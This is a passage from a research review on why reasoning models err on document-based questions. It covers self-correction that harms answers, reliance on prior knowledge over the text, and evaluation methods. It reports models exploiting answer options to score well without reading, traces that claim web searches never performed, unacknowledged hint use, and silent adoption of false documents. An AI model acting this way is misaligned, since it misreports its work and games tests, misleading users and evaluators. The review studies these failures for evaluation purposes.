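When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64% of the original steps were right, compared with 84% of their replacements. So out of every 100 corrections, between 20 and 36 replaced a wrong step with a right one, and at most 16 replaced a right step with a wrong one. The replacements were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer (20% compared with 5%).

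QwQ-32B's rejection of option A was a local check, because the model hadn't yet settled on a complete answer. Local checks help on average, at least in mathematics and science, where recalculating can show that a step is wrong, but this one did harm. There are fewer such tests for whether an option fairly describes a paper, so local checks could be less helpful on these questions.

Many wrong steps also do no damage. Lee and colleagues found that only 14.4% of the wrong steps in reasoning models' traces contributed to a wrong final answer. Nearly 80% led to no final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. A model that never abandoned a line of reasoning would lose this protection against its own errors.

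In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify rechecks of intermediate results in mathematics and found that about 85% to 95% only confirmed the earlier result. This is compatible with the 84% figure, which covers only the checks that led to a correction. The classification has no separate category for rechecks that discard a correct result, so it can't be used to count how many of the remaining rechecks were harmful.

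### Recovering from mistakes

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, August 2026) compares whole responses from small reasoning models with those from ordinary models in the same families. GPT-4o labelled each response for failures such as an invalid inference or a misread passage. The recovery rate is the share of responses with at least one failure that still end in a correct answer.

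| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 fields) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logical reading comprehension) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Reasoning models recovered from failures more than twice as often on three benchmarks. Among responses with a failure, those with a self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often. Harder questions could produce both fewer corrections and more wrong answers, so Nyandwi and colleagues also compared eight attempts by one model at each of 250 mathematics problems. Attempts with self-correction were still about 27 points more accurate than attempts at the same problem without it. This is stronger evidence that self-correction helps, although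 successful corrections may be easier to recognise as corrections.

The benefit of self-correction may be smaller in larger models. On MathVista, responses with self-correction were 30 points more accurate than those without it in a model with 2 billion parameters, but only 6 points more accurate in one with 32 billion.

On LogiQA2, the closest of these benchmarks to document questions, the reasoning models had an overall accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 58.4% for the ordinary models. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that quickly recognizing an argument's structure helps on this task.

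The recovery rates on LogiQA2 are harder to interpret. The failures include skipping necessary steps and reaching the right answer by wrong reasoning, so a response that takes a shortcut to the right answer counts as a recovery. Ordinary models took shortcuts in 34.2% of their LogiQA2 responses, compared with 20.3% for reasoning models. The ordinary models' higher recovery rate may therefore reflect successful shortcuts more than corrected errors. GPT-4o also saw the correct answer while labelling, which may have made it more likely to find failures in wrong responses.

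### Comparing remedies

Discouraging checking raises accuracy only if it prevents more harmful changes than corrections. In the earlier example, checking corrected 20 answers out of 100 and spoiled 12, so banning it would lower accuracy by 8 points. A selective method that prevented 6 of the 12 harmful changes and only 2 of the 20 corrections would raise accuracy by 4 points.

Long and colleagues' method tries to stop only unnecessary rechecks. They collected past rechecks and labeled each by whether it had corrected anything. When the model starts a new recheck, the method looks up similar cases and, if most were unnecessary, inserts a short instruction to move on. It doesn't interfere with changes of strategy. The method saved up to 20.3% of tokens while accuracy stayed about the same. This is better evidence that it saves time than that it prevents harm, because stable accuracy shows only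 that it stopped about as many harmful rechecks as useful ones.

Another approach is to make the checks more reliable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models to judge whether their own solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Half the solutions in each training batch were right and half were wrong, so a model that always approved or always objected would earn only half the reward. In principle, this discourages both missed errors and false alarms. A false alarm can lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

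The table compares this training with ordinary training on solving problems. In alternating training, the model switches between solving problems and judging solutions.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained to solve | Trained only to judge | Alternating training | Change in length when trained only to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | −24% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | −41% |
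| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | −74% |

Models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and used much less text. At all three sizes, models given alternating training were slightly more accurate than those given ordinary training. Training on solving problems did little to improve the models' judging. The smallest model correctly judged 46% of another model's solutions both before and after learning to solve problems, and 62% after learning to judge.

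Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge recovered more often than the one trained to solve. This test measures only recovery from mistakes. A matching test for harmful verification would give the model a correct partial solution and count how often the model abandoned it.

Verification training has the best case of these remedies for reducing harms without losing rescues, but the evidence comes from small models and mathematics. A test on documents could use multi-answer questions whose answer keys independent experts had confirmed. Researchers would sample several answers at fixed points in each trace, with and without the remedy, and count the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. They should also read the text around each change from right to wrong, to see whether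 the model had found something new in the document or had only changed its standard, as QwQ-32B did.

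## Answering from prior knowledge instead of the document

A model can also get a document question wrong by answering from what it learned in training. Dai and colleagues call this "overconfidence" and illustrate it with a trace from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The question asks which statements about how language models understand knowledge graphs are correct. A knowledge graph is a network of facts that researchers can give a model as short structured triples or ordinary sentences. The answer key lists B and D, but Claude chose B and C.

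The trace doesn't look much like an answer from memory. Claude starts by planning to search the PDF, then accepts B because of an experiment in the paper that measured models' attention. It rejects D, a statement about how language models differ, because it believes the paper describes one consistent preference. According to the answer key, the paper supports D, so Claude's claim about the paper is false.

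Dai and colleagues describe this example in two ways. They write that the model disregarded the paper and picked an option from its prior knowledge, but also that it failed to review the paper carefully and assumed there was nothing relevant in it. These behaviours differ because a model that recalls an answer gives it regardless of the document, while a model that searches badly misses the decisive passage and concludes that it isn't there. The example shows bad searching more clearly, although prior knowledge may have led the model towards C.

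As with analytical errors, a better search tool would help only if the model had missed the relevant passage. Readers can't be sure from a trace whether the model searched badly or answered from memory, because the model can cite the paper to support an answer it would have given anyway. A more direct test is to change the paper and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing one fact in the document

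Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, ran this test on two sets of questions about research papers. QASPER has 5,049 questions on 1,585 papers about language processing, and PeerQA has 579 questions from peer reviews of 208 papers. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers find the passage that determines the answer and change one fact in it, such as a name, a number or the direction of a result.
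2. They update any other mentions of that fact, so that the document stays consistent, and leave the question and the rest of the text alone.
3. They check that the edited document supports the new answer and no longer supports the old one.
4. They ask the model the same question about each version, in separate runs.

In the coffee trial, for example, an editor could change the 32 minutes to 41, which would make the delay 21 minutes instead of 12. A model that still answers 12 hasn't used the new figure.

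The test gives three main measures. Original accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly from the original document. Edited-document accuracy is the share that it answers correctly from the edited one. The bypass rate covers only the questions that the model got right at first:

bypass rate = (questions where the model keeps its original answer after the edit) ÷ (questions it answered correctly from the original document)

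The last two measures differ because a model can answer a question about the edited document incorrectly without repeating its old answer. If it answers 41 minutes, for example, it has used the new figure but misread it.

Xu and colleagues used the test to study distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). The student was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. The student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The table shows the QASPER results for this method and two simpler kinds of training.

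| Training | Original accuracy | Edited-document accuracy | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| On correct answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| On the teacher's written reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| Distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

Distillation made the student model better at answering questions about real papers but worse at noticing when a paper contradicted its prior knowledge. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown only the improvement. The other two kinds of training had the same effect to a lesser degree.

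The bypass rates before and after distillation cover slightly different questions, because the student got more of the original questions right after distillation. This can't explain the increase, because cases where the student was right at first and then kept its old answer also rose as a share of all questions, from about 10% to about 19%.

When Xu and colleagues paraphrased the documents without changing their meaning, distillation still raised accuracy, from 48.7% to 51.9%, so altered text alone doesn't explain the student's lower accuracy on edited documents. The pattern was the same but weaker on PeerQA, where accuracy rose 2.1 points on the original documents and fell 2.6 points on the edited ones.

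### Strong expectations and old answers

If the student keeps the original answer because of prior knowledge, bypass should be most common on questions where the starting model already favoured that answer most strongly. To test this, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the starting model favoured the original answer when given the question without the document. They then divided the questions into four equal groups by the strength of this preference.

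Distillation made the student ignore the edit more often, especially where it had a strong expectation. The bypass rate rose by about 5 points, to 17%, in the group with the weakest preference, and by about 20 points, to 49%, in the group with the strongest.

A model can have this kind of preference without having memorized the paper. If a question asks which language a dataset covers, a model that guesses "English" will often be right without reading anything. Training on ordinary documents rewards the guess as much as careful reading, since both produce the same answer. Xu and colleagues present the link as an association, which doesn't prove that recall caused the errors. The preferences may also be strongest where an edit makes a paper's content unusual, which the model could take for a mistake.

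The experiment shows that training can raise accuracy while weakening a model's use of the document, but not how often this happens in large reasoning models. It is limited evidence about the errors in ELAIPBench because the student models were small, wrote at most 768 tokens, and answered questions that had no answer options.

### When the document is false

Relying on the document can also produce a wrong answer. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested this on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They first asked multiple-choice questions without a document and kept those that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then put a false document supporting a wrong option before each question and asked for a short justification and the letter of an option.

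One question in their material is about a young man with a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. The correct next step is to drain fluid from around the heart. The false article argues for draining the space around the lungs instead, and it has the tone and references of an encyclopedia entry.

The models adopted the document's answer in most responses on every set of questions except FaithEval, the test in which passages contradict common sense. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often. Only about a third of responses included a warning to the user that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings.

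Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways models follow a false document. In silent adoption, the more common of the two, the model follows the document without mentioning a conflict. In flagged adoption, it points out the conflict and follows the document anyway. Every model was much more likely to keep its own answer when it flagged the conflict.

A model's reasoning and the justification it gives the user can also differ in how often they mention the conflict. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning, so someone who sees only the final response would miss many of these warnings. Claude mentioned it more often in its justification.

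Luo and colleagues also gave the models practical tasks, such as updating a hospital protocol with the contents of a false document. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The same five models rated the documents' plausibility, so the documents rated most plausible may be those whose errors the models were least able to detect.

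These results conflict less with the document-edit test than they first appear to. Even after distillation, the small Qwen model kept its old answer in only 36% of the cases where it could have, so in both studies models usually followed the document. The documents also differed. Luo and colleagues used short articles that argued for the false claim throughout, while Xu and colleagues changed one fact in a long paper, which a model could easily overlook.

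### Which source the model should follow

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to choose an option didn't specify whether to trust the document. Following the false article would be dangerous if a doctor were asking how to treat the patient with the stab wound, but the same answer would be correct if an editor were asking what the article recommends, though a warning would be useful. So a high rate of adopting the document's false claims doesn't mean a high error rate on questions about the document.

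*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested the same conflicts under different instructions. The researchers identified the answer each model consistently gave to a question, then gave the model a passage that agreed with this answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One question is about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model answers that a boulder made them, a plausible contradiction is that the gravity of Mars did, and an absurd one is that a dance party did.

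Some tasks told the model to rely only on the passage, and others told it to rely only on its own knowledge. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the six models, had trouble with both:

- When it had to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones it agreed with.
- When it had to use only its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage it agreed with, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one.

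So the model had trouble ignoring its memory when it was supposed to follow the passage, and ignoring the passage when it was supposed to answer from memory. The second problem was much worse when the contradiction was plausible. The questions came from collections of questions with more than one defensible answer, so a model that switched to the passage's answer disobeyed the instructions but didn't necessarily say something false.

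In other tasks, Sun and colleagues gave credit for selecting both the document's answer and the one from general knowledge, but the models often gave only one. When the two disagree and the user hasn't said which matters, the most useful response is often to report the disagreement.

DeepSeek's R1 sometimes handles conflicts between a document and its prior knowledge well. Marjanović and colleagues gave it 100 general-knowledge questions with passages containing wrong answers, and it gave the passage's answer 78% of the time. One reasoning trace includes a remark that the passage contradicts R1's prior knowledge, followed by an explicit decision to use the text the user supplied. That is the right way to answer a question about a document, provided that the user sees the remark.

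Many of the other 22% of R1's answers probably missed for reasons other than reliance on memory, such as wording that the grader didn't accept, since R1 gave the expected answer only 70% of the time even with correct passages. DeepSeek-V3, the related model without trained reasoning, also followed the wrong passages 78% of the time. At least in this pair, training a model to reason at length didn't noticeably change how often it followed the wrong passages.

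Conflicts between a document and prior knowledge can also distort grading when one model marks another's answers. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a passage says that people can treat a toothache at home with motor oil. A model correctly answered from the passage and repeated its advice, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. A multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key avoids this problem.

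### Answering from the options

A model can also use the answer options to answer without the document. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options from three general-knowledge benchmarks without the questions. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 picked the correct option 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions.

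One of these questions asks which item could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the correct answer, because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

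Many of the models' methods were less superficial. Balepur and colleagues read 180 traces and found that models also recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements and tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, a model's guess at the question matched the real one 83% of the time when it answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly. These methods take knowledge and skill, but if a model used them on a question about a document, its answer still wouldn't come from the document.

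Written reasoning raised accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw just the answer options, compared with at least 25 when they also saw the question. Longer reasoning added little more.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much options help when the model does see the question. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with options and without. To allow for lucky guesses, they worked out what a model would score if it knew only the answers it could give without options and guessed the rest. If it answers a share f of the questions correctly without options, and there are k options, the expected score is:

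f + (1 − f) ÷ k

A model that gets 60% right without options should score 70% with four options if it guesses at random on the questions it doesn't know. If it scores 90%, the other 20 points come from something the options provide.

Nearly every model beat its expected score, and reasoning models generally beat theirs by more than ordinary models did. Before the correction for guessing, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without them. Picking the option nearest to a wrong free-text answer explained only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

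Some of this gain is legitimate, because trying each option in an equation to see which one works is a valid way to solve a mathematics problem. The program that graded free-text answers was also strict, which would make the gap look larger. Still, a score that depends on the options overstates how well the model would do without them.

Harder distractors didn't reliably remove the advantage models get from the options alone. Raman and colleagues compared MMLU, which has four options per question, with MMLU-Pro, which has ten and is meant to be harder. After adjusting for the number of options, reasoning models gained more from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than ordinary models did on MMLU.

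The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to its actual mistake. For instance, a model that chooses the option that coffee shortens sleep may have relied on general knowledge about coffee, or it may have misread the document and then picked the option that seemed closest.

### Closed-book tests

A closed-book test asks the question without the document. It can take two forms, and comparing them with the ordinary test helps to separate the sources of an answer:

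| What the model receives | What it can answer from |
|---|---|
| Options only | Clues in the options, and knowledge about them |
| Question and options | The same, plus knowledge about the question |
| Document, question and options | All of these, plus the document |

If a model gets 30, 40 and 80 of 100 questions right under these three conditions, the document made the difference on at least 40 questions. For the other 40 correct answers, the document may have made no difference, or the model may have read it and found what it already believed. The document-edit test checks whether the model used the document when it had one, while a closed-book score only measures how many questions it could answer without one.

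By the formula above, a model that knew 20% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 40% closed-book on four-option questions.

A low closed-book score doesn't rule out errors from prior knowledge, because such errors lower the score. Choosing the same wrong answer with and without the document is a better sign of them, but a single match is weak evidence because it can happen by chance. If a model gets a question wrong both times and picks independently among three equally attractive distractors, its answers will match a third of the time. If one distractor is more attractive than the others, they will match more often, even if the model isn't using prior knowledge.

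These tests would be particularly useful for ELAIPBench. Dai and colleagues report no closed-book scores, and at least one of their sample questions seems answerable without the paper. That question, described earlier, asks what "recent research" suggests about limiting the damage from poor retrieval, without naming a paper. Option A relies "exclusively" on better retrieval, and option C on the "sheer volume" of documents. A reader could reject both as too crude. Since the prompt says that two or three options are correct, the reader would then have to choose both B and D, which are the keyed answers.

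The studies by Raman and by Balepur don't fill this gap, because Balepur and colleagues used no benchmark with documents, and only one of Raman and colleagues' 15 benchmarks includes reading passages. Those passages come from exams and are much shorter than a research paper. Options about the details of an unfamiliar paper may contain fewer clues to the answer than options about school science. But writers who have to produce convincing distractors for a technical paper may leave other clues, such as absolute wording in the false options.

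### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use only the document. This is worth doing because it makes clear which source the user wants, but it doesn't remove the problem. Sun and colleagues explicitly told models to ignore their own beliefs, but the models still did worse when the passage contradicted those beliefs. Varying the strength of the instructions changed overall accuracy but not this pattern.

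Repeating the passage in the prompt worked somewhat better. When the answer had to come from the passage, repetition helped about as much as, or more than, adding a written explanation of the contradiction. But repetition favours whatever the text says, true or false. Sun and colleagues warn that it can hurt when the model should rely on its own knowledge. The remaining mistakes tended towards the answer that appeared most often.

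Requiring a model to copy the relevant sentence before answering from it might help the model resist its prior knowledge. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to copy the sentence that answered a question, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted the models' beliefs. Contradictions became a problem when the models had to interpret the passage. The study didn't test copying and answering together.

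A model can quote a document accurately without the quotation supporting its answer. Evaluators in the QASPER experiment checked whether the passages cited by the student supported its statements. They found support for 69.8% of relevant statements before distillation and 57.0% after it, even though the answers became more accurate.

Quotations also work better for checking the options a model accepts than the ones it rejects. In the Claude example, a quotation rule might have exposed the choice of C, because Claude would have needed a passage that supported it. The rule would have helped less with the rejection of D, because Claude couldn't have quoted a passage to show that the document lacked evidence for it. At best, a rule could ask the model to quote a passage that contradicts the rejected option, and to search again if it finds none.

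Another remedy is to let the model decline to answer when the document lacks the evidence. Models vary widely in how well they do this. R1 answered "I don't know" for 94% of questions when its passage was irrelevant. When Xu and colleagues deleted the decisive evidence from a paper, the small Qwen model correctly declined only 22.0% of the time before distillation and 14.4% after it. The models differ greatly in size, but Qwen's task was also harder, because a paper with one missing fact still looks as though it should contain the answer, while an irrelevant passage is easy to recognize.

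A model can decline to answer a multiple-choice question only if one of the options allows it. Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option was correct, which was true a quarter of the time. When it was true, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs chose the new option on 58% of questions and a wrong option on the other 42%. It rarely chose the new option when another answer was correct. An option to decline therefore catches some errors while introducing few, but a model that chooses a different option may not have found good evidence for it.

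Training can address the cause more directly. Xu and colleagues paired each training question with two documents that support different answers, so a student that ignores the document must get one of them wrong. Alongside ordinary distillation, they added a penalty for each document:

penalty = max(0, m − s(supported answer) + s(other answer))

Here s is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the tokens of an answer, and m is a margin, set at 0.20. The penalty is zero only when s is higher for the supported answer than for the other answer by at least m. To avoid the penalty on both documents, the student has to switch which answer it assigns the higher s when the document changes.

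On QASPER, paired training raised accuracy on edited documents from 39.2% to 42.7% and cut the bypass rate from 35.8% to 25.9%, while lowering accuracy on the original documents by only half a point. Across both datasets and two student sizes, it recovered 54% to 66% of the edited-document accuracy that ordinary distillation had lost, and kept 80% to 85% of distillation's gain on original documents. It helped most where the student's prior preference was strongest, cutting the bypass rate there from 49% to 35%.

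Pairing is only a partial repair, since the starting model still had a lower bypass rate (20.1%) and higher accuracy on edited documents (44.5%). Showing the teacher the exact passage that decided each answer worked better. The student, which never saw these hints, reached 60.6% accuracy on the original documents and 52.6% on the edited ones, and its bypass rate fell to 14.8%. This method needs someone to mark the decisive passage for every training question, but paired training also needs someone to edit and check a second document for each question.

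A model that follows documents more closely will also follow false ones more closely. Xu and colleagues caution that following an edited document isn't a general measure of trustworthiness, because real documents can be mistaken or deliberately misleading. The training helps with questions about what a contract says, but it would make matters worse for the doctor with the false article unless the model also learned to point out the conflict, which neither the penalty nor the bypass rate rewards.

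## Telling the three errors apart

Two models can give the same wrong answer for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Three tests help identify that reason. Forcing the model to answer partway through its trace shows whether it had reached the correct answer earlier. Editing the document shows whether the answer depends on the passage that settles the question. Reading the trace shows where it first departs from the document.

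### A sorting procedure

An answer marked wrong shouldn't be sorted if the answer key is faulty, the output hit a token limit or the grading program misread the answer letter. Asking the question several more times also helps, since many errors don't recur. Ku put 1,037 LSAT questions to GPT-5 five times each. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 questions, but most of its five answers were right on 18 of those.

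An error that does recur can go through these steps:

1. Use prefix probing, with about ten forced answers at each point in the trace. If the correct answer clearly dominates at two or more consecutive points, and the model then replaces it while rechecking, the error is harmful verification.
2. If the model never held the correct answer, edit the decisive passage so that the document supports a different answer, and ask again several times. If the model keeps its old answer, it either relied on prior knowledge or overlooked the passage. A closed-book test helps to decide which, because a model that relied on prior knowledge will usually give the same wrong answer without the document.
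3. If the answer changes with the passage, the error is analytical. Read the trace from the start and find the first statement that the document doesn't support. That statement shows whether the model misread a passage, combined facts wrongly or misjudged an option.

On a multi-answer question, "the correct answer" in step 1 means the exact set of correct options.

Taking ten samples at each point and requiring two consecutive points to pass guards against the lucky hits described earlier. Suppose a model is equally likely to give the correct answer or one particular wrong answer throughout a trace, and a researcher probes it at 20 points. If the rule requires at least eight correct answers out of ten at each of two consecutive points, the model passes about 5% of the time.

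### A worked example

Suppose the document is this invented warranty:

> The warranty covers the kettle for 12 months from delivery. It covers the heating element for a further 24 months. The owner must report a fault within 30 days of noticing it.

Which statements does the warranty support?

- A. The heating element has 24 months of cover in total.
- B. The heating element has 36 months of cover in total.
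- C. The heating element has 48 months of cover in total.
- D. The owner has 30 days to report a fault after noticing it.

The correct options are B and D, since 12 plus 24 is 36. Three models all answer A and D, with different traces.

The misreading trace:

1. The owner has 30 days to report a fault, so D is right.
2. The warranty covers the heating element for 24 months.
3. So A is right, and the periods in B and C are too long.
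4. The answer is A and D.

The rechecking trace:

1. The owner has 30 days to report a fault, so D is right.
2. The heating element gets 12 months plus a further 24, which makes 36.
3. So B and D are right.
4. But wait, the only figure the warranty gives for the heating element is 24 months.
5. The answer is A and D.

The recall trace:

1. The owner has 30 days to report a fault, so D is right.
2. Kettles normally come with a two-year warranty.
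3. These terms look standard, so the heating element has 24 months.
4. The answer is A and D.

For the edit test, a researcher changes "a further 24 months" to "a further 36 months". The total is now 48 months, so the correct options become C and D. The tests might return the following:

| Test | Misreading trace | Rechecking trace | Recall trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | A, D at every point | B, D after steps 2 and 3, then A, D | A, D at every point |
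| Answer after the edit | B, D | B, D | A, D |
| First unsupported step | Step 2, which ignores "further" | Step 4, which ignores "further" | Step 2, which brings in an outside fact |
| Error | Analytical error | Harmful verification | Answering from prior knowledge |

After the edit, the misreading model takes 36 months as the total, as it took 24 before. Its answer is still wrong, but it changes with the text. The recall model gives the same answer regardless of the warranty's terms.

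The new figure has to make the recalled answer wrong. If the researcher had changed the passage to "a further 12 months", the correct total would have been 24 months, and the recall model would have answered correctly without reading the passage.

Deleting the passage is a weaker test than changing it, because a model that relied on the passage may switch to general knowledge once the document no longer contains the answer.

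A model that overlooks the sentence about the heating element can look like the recall model in the edit test, because the edit doesn't change its answer either. It would probably apply the general 12-month term to the element and select D alone, before and after the edit. Without the warranty, the first model would have no source for the 12 months, but the recall model could still produce its two-year figure.

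### Mixed cases

A model may start with a lucky answer and then drop it. If the misreading model is forced to answer before it has written anything and picks B and D in four samples out of ten, the answer fails the stability rule and the error is still analytical. But if the model tends to pick the middle of three numbers, it might choose B and D nine times out of ten at several early points, which passes the rule. The researcher can then force an answer at the same points with the edited warranty. If the model still picks B and D when the total is 48 months, it never worked out the 36 months, and it would be misleading to call dropping that guess harmful verification.

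In another mixed case, a model uses a faulty check to support a recalled answer. It starts from the usual two-year warranty, finds "24 months" in the text and treats this as confirmation. Although the mistake happens during a check, it isn't harmful verification, because B and D was never the model's answer. The trace contains both an outside fact and a misreading, and the edit test shows which one controls the answer. If the model switches to B and D after the edit, the misreading was in control. Prior knowledge was in control if the model keeps A and D and explains away the 36 months.

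On multi-answer questions, a model can also reverse its judgement of a single option. Suppose the correct answer is B and D. A model accepts D, then rejects it because 30 days seems too short to be binding, then correctly works out the 36 months and answers B alone. Exact-set scoring gives it zero. Unless forced answers show B and D together at some point, the model lost a correct judgement but not a complete correct answer. QwQ-32B made this kind of reversal in the ELAIPBench example. Researchers can track each option separately and report separate counts of complete answers lost and single judgements lost.

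### Measuring agreement between coders

A coder still has to decide where a trace first departs from the document and whether a change of answer came during a recheck. Coders can disagree about either, so a study should have at least two of them label the same traces independently. Dai and colleagues sorted errors by hand but did not report a rate of agreement.

The raw percentage of matching labels can mislead, because coders who use one label most of the time will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

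κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two coders sort 100 errors. Each labels 60 as harmful verification, 30 as analytical and 10 as prior knowledge, and they agree on 80. Then pₑ is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46, and kappa is 0.34 ÷ 0.54, or 0.63.

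Now suppose each coder calls 90 of the errors harmful verification and puts 5 in each of the other categories. If they again agree on 80, pₑ is 0.815 and kappa is −0.08. All 80 matches are harmful verification, so the coders never agree on an example of either other error.

A high kappa is possible when the question is narrow. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines attention, which determines how strongly each earlier word influences the next. For each of 200 mathematics solutions by a small reasoning model, three people judged whether the model's attention moved steadily forward through the trace and returned to the key steps as it wrote its answer. They disagreed on only three solutions, which corresponds to an average kappa of about 0.97 between pairs of judges.

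The three error categories are harder to apply than this yes-or-no question. The coders' agreement could also reflect a shared bias. The labels in that study combined the attention pattern with whether the solution was correct, so all three coders probably knew which solutions were right, which could have pushed them towards the same judgement.

### Models as coders

Traces often run to thousands of words, so many researchers have another model code them. The BAAI FlagEval team (2025), in *FlagEval Findings Report*, gave GPT-4.1-mini each question with the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For every trace, the judge model answered nine questions with yes, no or "N/A", after a brief justification:

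- Does the final answer match the reference answer?
- Does the trace settle on an answer that contradicts the final one?
- Does the trace imply a guess?
- Is the final answer certain where the trace expresses doubt?
- Does the trace repeat a strategy that has already failed?
- Does it claim a web search?
- Does it claim the use of other tools?
- Does the final answer break a formatting instruction?
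- Does the trace or answer ignore an instruction not to do something?

Several of these questions help tell the three errors apart, though none identifies them directly. The table shows the lowest and highest rates among 14 model configurations answering questions without documents.

| Finding | College course problems | Word puzzles | Obscure factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace contradicts the final answer | 0–8.0% | 0–14.9% | 0–3.2% |
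| Trace implies a guess | 0–12.5% | 10.5–75.9% | 0–79.4% |
| Answer certain, trace in doubt | 0–52.5% | 15.8–93.7% | 0–89.6% |
| Trace claims a web search | 0–0.6% | 0–4.1% | 0–40.4% |

The 40.4% figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no web search. When a model says in its trace that it has checked something, that is therefore poor evidence that it did. This matters for identifying harmful verification, because a trace may describe a careful second look at the document that had no effect on the answer.

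The FlagEval team reviewed a sample of the judge's labels and found very few obvious errors. But a reviewer who looks only for obvious errors will let borderline labels pass, and sorting wrong answers involves many borderline cases.

Automated coders can disagree widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that influenced their answers. A Claude Sonnet judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful in this sense, while a second method combining keyword matching with another model gave 82.6%. The two differed by 43 percentage points on one type of hint. A study that relies on a judge model should therefore have people label some of the same traces and report kappa for each category.

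### Grading a trace option by option

In the option-by-option grading of LSAT traces described earlier, Ku gave up to two points for each of five options, one for the right judgement and one for the right reason. A trace could earn the second point only if it had earned the first, and it earned nothing for an option it didn't address. Ku divided the total by 10 to get a score from 0 to 1.

Traces with correct answers average 0.89 and those with wrong answers average 0.47, but part of this gap follows from the scoring. When a model picks the wrong letter, it has usually accepted one wrong option and rejected the correct one, which loses four points and limits the score to 0.6. The average of 0.47 is more than three quarters of that maximum, so the model usually judged the other three options fairly well.

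Grading of this kind shows which option a trace got wrong, but not when. On the kettle question, the misreading trace would earn three of eight points, two for D and one for rejecting C for the wrong reason. The rechecking trace would earn only the two points for D, because it ends by rejecting B and never discusses C. It scores lower even though it had worked out the 36 months. To detect harmful verification, a grader would have to score each option at several stages of the trace.

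Ku also used the graded traces to train a small model to score reasoning. When this scorer chose the best of five responses to each of 77 new questions, it got 49 right, compared with 43 for a majority vote. Exactly one of the two methods was right on 12 questions, and on nine of those it was the scorer. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the grades capture good reasoning.

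### Hidden and incomplete traces

Prefix probing needs the full trace, but the three closed models in Ku's study returned only summaries of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4 also passed its full reasoning from one turn to the next, but it was encrypted, so users couldn't read it. Outsiders can still run the edit test on such models because it needs only their final answers, but they can't establish that a model held the correct answer and then dropped it.

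Summaries also make contradictions hard to interpret. One of the FlagEval puzzles asks for a fruit and an animal, where turning the first letter of one upside down gives the other. In the summary of its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly settles on "mango" and "walrus", but its response gives "mango" and "worm". The model may have changed its answer at the last moment, or the summary may have left out its reasoning about "worm".

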